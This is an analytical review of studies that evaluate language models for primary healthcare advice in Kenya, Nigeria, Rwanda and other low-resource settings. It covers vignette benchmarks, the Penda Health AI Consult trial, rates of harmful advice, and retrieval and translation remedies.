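*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of Kenyan doctors with those of GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma. The 507 vignettes came from cases written by nurses in three Kenyan counties and covered 12 areas of care, from child health to emergencies. Six family physicians with at least ten years of experience graded the answers. The table shows average scores, where 5 is always best.

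| Criterion | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Includes critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Accurate, expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agrees with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clear and professional | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
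| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Fits local conditions | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

o3 scored highest on most criteria, but the five models' scores were close. MedGemma, which may be small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, was within about half a point of o3 on most criteria. The study gives no hallucination rate because no criterion measured hallucination separately. An invented fact could lower the scores for accuracy and harm, but so could a poor choice of treatment.

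### Why the clinicians scored so low

The Kenyan doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A longer answer has more room for danger signs, alternative diagnoses and follow-up. The graders didn't mark the models down for unnecessary information, but a nurse with a queue of patients might prefer a shorter answer.

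The doctors and the models also had different tasks. The doctors wrote as they would to a nurse, and could reasonably assume she knew the basics. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect advice that was sensible for a clinic with few resources.

The 51 Kenyan doctors wrote more than 5,300 answers by hand in a workshop, about a hundred each, which probably made their answers worse. More than half had less than a year of experience. That is normal for Kenyan primary care, so a model that outscores them gives better advice than a nurse is likely to get, but not necessarily better than the best advice available in Kenya. The researchers removed 231 poor or incomplete answers before grading, which probably raised the doctors' average.

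Blinding may have failed too, because a grader can often recognize a model's answer by its length and structure. Rutunda and colleagues noticed that their graders seemed to favour structured, comprehensive answers. If graders associate that style with quality, models will get higher scores even when the medical content is the same.

The Kenyan graders agreed poorly with each other, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55. Nearly uniform scores lower kappa, so these values don't mean the grades were random, but the poor agreement makes small differences between models unreliable. It can't easily explain why the models scored more than a point higher than the doctors on most criteria, though a shared preference among the graders for long answers could explain part of that gap.

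### Local conditions and bias

The high scores for fit with local conditions are surprising given how poorly models had matched African herbal remedies to diseases, but the Kenyan vignettes covered ordinary primary care, for which national and international guidelines exist. The prompt also told the models that they were in Kenya and should use local guidelines where appropriate. So models can adapt their answers to a country when told to, but a nurse who types only her question might get an answer that fits her clinic less well.

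Graders can also only partly judge whether an answer suits the local setting. A Kenyan physician knows which drugs clinics usually stock but, like the models, has no information on whether a particular nurse's clinic ran out of one last week.

The near-perfect scores for avoiding bias are weak evidence of fairness because the graders saw only one version of each case. They could spot an offensive stereotype but could not tell whether a model treated groups differently.

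### When health workers use a model

In practice, a health worker would usually read a model's answer and decide what to tell the patient. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, tested this in Lagos, Nigeria, with 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers. Each answered 15 questions that women had asked about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections, first without a language model and then again with ChatGPT-3.5.

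Four clinicians graded the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5. With ChatGPT, the median rose from 3 to 4 for completeness, empathy and overall preference. The medians for accuracy and safety stayed at 4, though the scores were somewhat higher with ChatGPT. The extension workers, who had the least training, generally improved the most. The answers also grew from about 75 words to 120.

The effect of ChatGPT is uncertain because all participants answered the questions without it first. Some of the improvement in the second round could come from having already thought about each question. Giving half the participants ChatGPT first would have helped to separate the two effects.

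Eight women without clinical training also compared 128 pairs of answers without knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped to write. They trusted the answers written with ChatGPT's help more in 60% of all comparisons, and in 70% of those where an extension worker had written both answers. The women had no way to check whether the answers they trusted more were also more accurate. Extension workers were less likely than doctors to say they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. The people who could benefit most from the model may therefore be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

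The study appeared in November 2026, but the participants did their work in March 2024 with a model that is now obsolete. A current model would probably give better advice, but the study can't show whether health workers would check that advice more or less carefully.

### Knowledge of past epidemics

Health officials might also ask models about whole populations, such as how many people an earlier outbreak infected or how a country recruited nurses to deal with it. A wrong figure could distort plans for an entire district. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The models had written the questions themselves from journal articles and World Health Organization reports.

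A language-processing program, not a clinician, graded the answers by comparing them with the source passages. It labelled 32.8% as contradictions, 5.8% as supported and the rest as neutral. The contradiction rate was 25% for Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, 38% for GPT-4 and 43% for Gemini Pro. Such programs can label true answers as contradictions, as one did with the answers in Armenian, so these figures are rough. Hasan also combined several measures into one score for factual accuracy, but that score should be ignored because a fifth of its weight comes from judge ratings that he generated artificially when a file was missing.

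Hasan measured how similar the four models' answers were, and they differed widely on 18 of the 25 COVID-19 questions but on none of the questions about other diseases. If scarce text were the main problem, the models would probably have disagreed more about Nipah virus, which is far less well documented. Hasan suggests that guidance on COVID-19 changed so often that the training text contradicts itself. Similar answers can all be wrong, so the result doesn't show that the models knew more about Nipah, but it suggests that plenty of text may not help much when the text is inconsistent.

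### Better than a clinician, worse than in English

Models outscored clinicians in Rwanda, while locally run models averaged about zero in the Hausa study, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Hausa study used matched questions to compare each model with itself in English, while the Rwandan study used expert grading to compare models with people. A model can do worse in a local language than in English and still give better answers than a junior doctor who is short of time. In Rwanda, the models lost 0.15 points in Kinyarwanda, and Gemini's overall lead over the general practitioners was 0.83.

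The choice of model matters even more. Four of the five models tested in Rwanda were large general models accessed over the internet. The fifth, Meditron-70B, is an open medical model, and it failed completely in Kinyarwanda. This agrees with the matched tests, in which medical training in English didn't carry over to African languages. MedGemma's good results in Kenya are consistent with this, because all the Kenyan questions and answers were in English. The Nigerian study was also in English.

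The questions in Rwanda were probably easier to answer than many a deployed system would receive. The researchers had trained the health workers to give the patient's age, symptoms and history. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were inaudible, incomplete or badly structured, and linguists corrected the transcripts. A deployed system would have to answer the rejected questions too, and would sometimes transcribe the others incorrectly. The Hausa study, by contrast, included questions designed to invite dangerous mistakes.

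Some scales also penalize the same mistake more than others. The zinc overdose lowered the average over 11 criteria from 5 to 3.9, but on the Hausa study's scale it would have drawn the maximum deduction of 3 points. The Rwandan and Kenyan results are therefore good evidence that strong models give fuller and generally sounder advice than the clinicians a health worker could consult, but weaker evidence that the models rarely give dangerous advice.

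### What grades leave out

Rare mistakes are hard to find by grading a few hundred answers. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every thousand answers, a sample of 506 would contain no dangerous answers about 60% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁶ ≈ 0.60). Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and if each asked one question a day, a model with that error rate would give dangerous advice about 60 times a day. Checking every answer by hand isn't practical. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that it would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their graders.

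The graders also read only one answer to each question. A health worker could ask a follow-up question, which might expose an error or lead the model to make another.

Above all, a grade doesn't show whether anyone acts on the answer. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American physicians, who each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for the other two. Access to AI raised their scores modestly, but they still did worse than the best models alone.

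Many of the physicians hardly used GPT-5.4. Only 72 sent it any messages, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. They also left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice, because each contained things the other had missed.

A community health worker might follow a model's advice more closely than these physicians did, because she has less training with which to judge it. But she may be unable to follow it if the clinic has no drugs or the family can't pay for transport to a hospital. Graders can't tell from the text of an answer whether health workers will follow it or be able to. Finding out requires records from working clinics and trials that follow patients, such as the randomized trial in Kenya.

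## Deployed systems: clinic records and a randomized trial in Kenya

Much of the evidence on whether clinicians use a model's advice and whether it helps patients comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, treat most patients there and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024 they have had AI Consult, a program that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o for a second opinion.

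In the first version, the officer had to click a button to get advice. The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks visits automatically. A 2026 randomized trial and a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI tested the second version, while a safety review from March 2026 covers the first.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. The officer types the patient's complaint, history, examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Each time she leaves one of the main fields, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifying details. The prompt also contains information on diseases in Kenya, a summary of guidelines, and examples of good and bad notes.

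The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until she acknowledges it. She then decides whether to change anything, and if she does, the model checks the notes again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the blood test also showed a haemoglobin level of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells. The model warned that the diagnosis left out anaemia, and the officer added it. The warning needed no rare knowledge, since textbooks explain what these results mean. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer describes a yellow alert about a baby's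 fast heart rate that led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The timing of the check affects whether officers use the advice. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers also start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Early in 2025, the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

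### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. The larger total probably comes from a typing error that swapped two digits, since OpenAI gives the first group as 20,859.

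To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, counting a 1 or 2 as an error. In March and April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

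The physicians rated the visits from written notes, without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician told a mother which danger signs to watch for but didn't write it down, a rater would probably count the advice as missing. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians recorded rather than in the care they gave. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (κ = 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but a shared preference for fuller notes could create one.

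GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a larger drop in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinicians had been writing for a language model and had learned what kind of notes it rates well.

Coaching also contributed. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance, and clinicians who could see the red warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians, and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. Because this coaching was for the tool's users, the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with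 the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the 18 people who wrote the paper worked for Penda or OpenAI. Blinding the raters limits how much this could affect the scores, but both organizations had an interest in a good result.

The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' later choices can also be misleading about the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

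Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain. The model had produced several red warnings, but the clinician was in the group that couldn't see them. The other was a baby with low oxygen. The model had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warning. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

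### How often the advice was wrong

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked directly for bad advice in a random sample of consultations, balanced by age. The consultations took place from July to September 2024, and in each one an officer had asked the system's first version for a full review. Doctors licensed in Kenya compared the officer's original note, the model's advice and the final note. Each of the 1,469 cases had one reviewer, and a tenth had a second.

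| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the officer's original note | 547 | 37% |
| Advice at least mostly followed local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Advice contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| Advice was potentially harmful | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final note | 67 | 4.6% |
| Advice led the officer to reduce a risk | 118 | 8.0% |

Here "hallucination" means fabricated or clinically inaccurate information. Among the hallucinations that the reviewers explained, the largest group, 14 of the 50, involved drug names or abbreviations. In one case the model read "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Another eight contradicted the note or went beyond it, for example by stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note didn't mention hydration. In eight more, the model misinterpreted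 a measurement. For example, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where slightly lower values are normal. Such mistakes fit the idea that models default to what is typical of better-documented places.

Only 14 pieces of advice departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones must have at least mostly followed them. Advice can be right for one illness and still be harmful because it overlooks another. For example, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, though the test could have revealed a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb. Inappropriate medicines were the most common problem (54 cases), followed by the omission of an important possible diagnosis (37).

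Only seven answers clearly failed to suit the patient's culture or resources. But Agweyu and colleagues report that inappropriate advice often involved tests the clinics lacked or drugs that weren't on local lists. Officers said such answers reduced their confidence in the tool, which may have made them ignore good advice too.

The rate of harmful advice depends heavily on who judges it. Penda's staff had earlier checked 100 of the first version's answers and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 3 in 10,000. In the later study, one reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 cases with major safety concerns.

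Officers appeared to adopt 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the helpful advice. A later check of the major concerns found that many involved the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can follow such advice without changing her plan, whereas helpful advice usually requires a change, which would explain part of the gap. The finding also means that some of the harm came from the model echoing officers' mistakes.

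Penda's follow-up found no patients who had suffered because of the harmful advice. The study had no comparison group, and officers chose when to ask for help, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have without the tool.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this with a trial at all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the second version of AI Consult and 51 to use the same electronic record without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, whom research assistants phoned after 3 and 14 days.

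The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the best estimate after adjustment is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. But the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

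Without adjustment, the odds ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560) = 1.08, which slightly favors the group without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but an uneven split of patients within clinics is a likely cause. They randomized officers, and some clinics happened to have far more patients in one group. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the tool's group, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is. The invented figures below show how.

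| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Treatment fails less often with the tool at each clinic but more often overall, because most of the tool's patients are at clinic A, where failures are common. An adjusted analysis avoids this distortion by comparing patients mostly within the same clinic. The trial's analysis also allowed for differences between individual officers, so a few busy officers with unusual outcomes couldn't dominate the overall result.

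The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this count overstates the support for it because the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. The adjusted figure is still the better one, but it does not prove a benefit. NPR, for example, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the tool's group actually had more failures.

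Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other. Together these are less than 1% of the 9,691 patients, but they equal nearly half the number of failures (196). The researchers also left out 254 visits in which the wrong officer may have treated the patient or had access to the tool.

### Why the trial could miss a benefit or a harm

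The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned, and the benefit they had assumed was very large. Bilal Mateen, who helped lead the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

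Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better treatment of a cold, for example, can't do much to reduce failures.

Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool before. Penda's earlier rollout to half its clinicians ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began on 22 April. During the rollout, the share of tool users' visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the users were learning from the tool. Those who moved to the comparison group would have kept what they had learned, making the tool's effect look smaller.

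The officers' notes did improve. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the tool (odds ratio 1.74). The results were similar for the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the note (1.68). All three intervals excluded 1.

The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, but the estimates were imprecise. For wrong malaria prescriptions, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 3.43. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The spending comparison was one of several analyses they added after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes software development and support.

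Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or were hospitalized. Reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool, but the interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of such events by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled them. The 14-day follow-up would also miss slower harms, such as those from an overlooked cancer, and the trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival.

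The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored it, also has a stake in the tool's success because PATH's chief AI officer, Mateen, is working to introduce the tool in other countries.

### The same patients, judged from notes and in person

The Kenyan results do not show whether better notes mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Community health extension workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic also examined and treated each patient without using either plan. The physician then compared the two plans without being told which was which.

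The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (36% compared with 38%) but included more useless tests.

Laboratory results were also mixed. After the model's feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each came back positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model's advice to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment was good, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug, which made the plan worse.

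Senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also used written records to judge the plans for 59 patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met these patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and 90% of the revised ones. The team had picked patients with large errors or large changes, so these rates don't apply to the clinics as a whole, but they show how much the measured error rate can depend on who reviews the plans.

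Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The senior doctors gave more credit for extra treatment, perhaps because they knew more about its long-term benefits. The physicians on site may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the pills. They also missed nearly all the cases of anaemia that the extra tests revealed. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the improvements in diagnosis and treatment in Kenya, which were also judged by people reading notes. In a version of the paper for the World Bank, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

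### Other trials and single cases

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a study in Rwanda that should show how well a model handles real conversations instead of notes or tidy questions. Under the plan, community health workers record 800 consultations on their phones. Software translates the recordings from Kinyarwanda into English, and GPT-4 then suggests diagnoses and whether to refer the patient. Doctors judge its decisions and those of the health workers, but its suggestions do not affect the patients' care.

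The team expected results in late 2025, but PATH's *Large language models for health equity*, a web page on its African research, lists only the plan and a press release. The page lists the same two items for a Nigerian trial of a voice hotline for extension workers. Many of these workers have only ordinary mobile phones and no internet access, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*.

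In a completed trial in China, a middle-income country, Tao, Zhou and Ding tested PreA, a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. Patients who used it rated communication as easier, with an average score of 3.99 compared with 3.44. Patients can find communication easy and still receive bad advice, so this result is only weak evidence about medical errors.

Case reports can describe harms too rare to show up in a trial. In 2025, Eichenberger and colleagues reported on a 60-year-old American who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital with paranoia and later developed hallucinations, both caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw his ChatGPT conversation, but when they asked an older version what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without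 a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may have given him an answer that was correct for those uses but not for food.

One case can show that a kind of harm is possible but not how common it is. A similar poisoning in a low-income country could easily go unreported, because a doctor would have to suspect bromide, find a laboratory that could measure it, ask about chatbots, and have time to publish the case. A lack of such reports would not be evidence of safety. Penda's safety reports provide some of the missing information for clinics, but they don't cover people who ask a chatbot at home.

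### What human review catches

A clinician who checks a model's advice can stop a mistake from reaching the patient, but can also reject good advice. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would move a health worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it. Health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would move the plan closer and 34% of those that would move it further away. They therefore reduced the effect of the model's advice but did little to separate good advice from bad.

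In the Kenyan trial, ignored warnings were a bigger problem than bad advice. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 28% of cases.

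The balance can change if a model is wrong more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced got 80% of the ratings right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions and started with ten correct ones to build trust, so the drop may differ in size in clinics. But the experiment suggests that less experienced staff, on whom many poor clinics depend, are more likely to accept a model's errors.

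Penda's staff also have reliable computers, laboratories, pharmacies and regular training, which many clinics lack. An earlier set of automatic reminders had already raised their adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic with weaker care has more room to improve, but it may not be able to do the tests or supply the drugs that a model recommends.

The studies in Kenya and Nigeria also reveal little about how models handle low-resource languages. A patient in Kano may describe her symptoms in Hausa, but the model receives a health worker's notes in English. The health worker has already translated the patient's words, asked follow-up questions, and added a temperature or a test result.

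A patient who asks a chatbot alone has to do all this herself. She may leave out an important symptom or insist on a wrong diagnosis, and a small model may misunderstand her Hausa. If it then tells her to stop her tuberculosis treatment too early, no clinical officer is there to overrule it.

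## Intervention experiments: what reduces the errors when data are scarce

When medical text in a language such as Hausa is scarce and cannot be produced quickly, developers can try to reduce errors by giving a model the right document to read, translating the question, training the model further, or checking its answers. These remedies need guidelines, translators, local data and qualified graders, which are often scarce in the same places as training text.

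### Retrieval from treatment guidelines

Suppose a health ministry wants a language model to follow its tuberculosis guideline. Software cuts the guideline into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a nurse asks whether a patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment, the software converts her question the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar numbers. Ideally, one of them gives the treatment length as six months. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer that cites the page. The model doesn't need to have memorized the rule, and the nurse can check the source.

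*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of this kind for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android device and searches 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines and national standards. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, then answers from the three closest passages. Ren tested the system on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, using a judge model to count how many key facts from an expert's answer appeared in the system's answer.

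| Prompt | Key facts without retrieval | Key facts with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| Revised to discourage evasive answers | 32.8% | 27.9% |

Retrieval made the answers slightly less complete with both prompts and left the rate of harmful answers about the same. In a second test, it lowered scores more for larger models than for smaller ones. The larger models had probably stored much of the information already, so the retrieved passages added mostly distracting text.

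Ren concludes that the search works well and that the small model makes poor use of what it finds. But the search was probably part of the problem, because only about 40% of the passages it fetched for the Kenyan cases were useful, compared with about 78% for questions built to test it. A review, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, also found no gain in accuracy in the one retrieval system it covered, though the system became easier to use.

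Retrieval helped much more when models were weak in the language of the question. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2026) tested nine open models on 125 exam questions in six languages. The medical library used for retrieval was in English and included research abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy in four of the languages.

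| Language of question | No retrieval | Medical library | English web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Spanish | 69.4% | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Basque | 55.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

Fetching half the documents in English and half in the local language worked even better for Basque and Kazakh, but lowered accuracy for Spanish, French and Italian.

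The improvement may have come more from having background text in English than from new facts. Accuracy still rose to 66.2% in Basque and 64.2% in Kazakh when a language model wrote that text without a web search. The web search may also have returned some of the exam answers, since the questions come from published Spanish exams.

Yeginbergen and colleagues report that retrieval lowered the accuracy of models with 70 billion or more parameters by 2.4% on average. But in their results, English web search raised the accuracy of both such models, from 77.1% to 78.8% for Llama 70B and from 72.9% to 77.1% for Qwen 72B. Qwen's gain came almost entirely from Basque and Kazakh. Retrieval may therefore still help a large model in the languages it handles worst.

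### Missing, outdated and foreign-language guidelines

For 3.5% of the Kenyan cases, none of seven search methods found any relevant passage in Ren's library. For another 7.1%, none found a passage with complete, specific information. The search can also miss a passage that is in the library. When the question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the system found a section on treatment and named several drugs. When the question described the same woman as having hyperemesis gravidarum, the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the system found a definition and a student exercise, and recommended only "an antiemetic".

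Guidelines can also contradict each other. Ren found 16 such conflicts. For example, a field manual recommends another dose of emergency contraception if a woman vomits within three hours of taking it, while the WHO recommends one only if she vomits within two. Keeping an old edition of a guideline beside a new one can cause the same problem. If the library holds only the old edition, there is no conflict to reveal that it is out of date. Models usually follow a supplied document even when it contradicts a well-known fact, so an outdated guideline can make a good model give obsolete advice.

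A guideline is harder to find when it is in a different language from the question. In tests on specialized Arabic and English documents, *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) found that performance dropped by 30–50% in such cases because the search favoured passages in the language of the question. Retrieving an equal number of documents in each language significantly reduced the problem. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farming advice, notes that retrieval is also harder in low-resource languages because software splits their words into fragments and people often ask in everyday words while documents use formal ones. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), some embedding models may not cover the language at all.

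When data are scarce, the only sources available to search may be poor. In *Two-Layer Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, Das, Ge and colleagues (2025) summarized Reddit posts to answer 20 questions about ketamine and xylazine, an animal sedative found in street drugs. They compared GPT-4 with a small local model but didn't test either without retrieval. They report no significant difference in how often the summaries added unsupported information. However, their test statistic is consistent only with unsupported information being found in 8 of 37 ratings for one model, apparently GPT-4, and 1 of 39 for the other. A difference that large would be unlikely to happen by chance (P = 0.01), so the small model may have been more faithful to the posts. But a faithful summary also repeats any misinformation in the posts, so reducing hallucination here can increase parroting.

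### Translation into English and back

A system can translate a Hausa question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This should help when a model has stored the relevant knowledge but can't use it in Hausa. The Basque results give a rough idea of the possible gain. Without retrieval, the nine models were 17 points more accurate in English than on the same questions in Basque, so perfect translation would have raised accuracy more than English web search did (12.6 points). Translation can also reduce echoing, as it did in Pokharel and Agrawal's test, though with well-resourced languages and general questions.

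Machine translations of medical text can be less accurate in languages with little training data. In Yang and colleagues' project, medical experts rated the accuracy of machine translations at 4.93 out of 5 for French, 4.41 for Swahili and 3.74 for Yoruba. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professional translators on Spanish and Portuguese discharge instructions but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

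*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples of mistranslation from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. Google's Gemini translated a question about shortness of breath as "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" It translated a patient's concern about chest pain as "My heart is aching and I am very troubled", which a model could easily mistake for grief. Both sentences are fluent English, so a model that receives only the translation has no sign that a symptom was lost.

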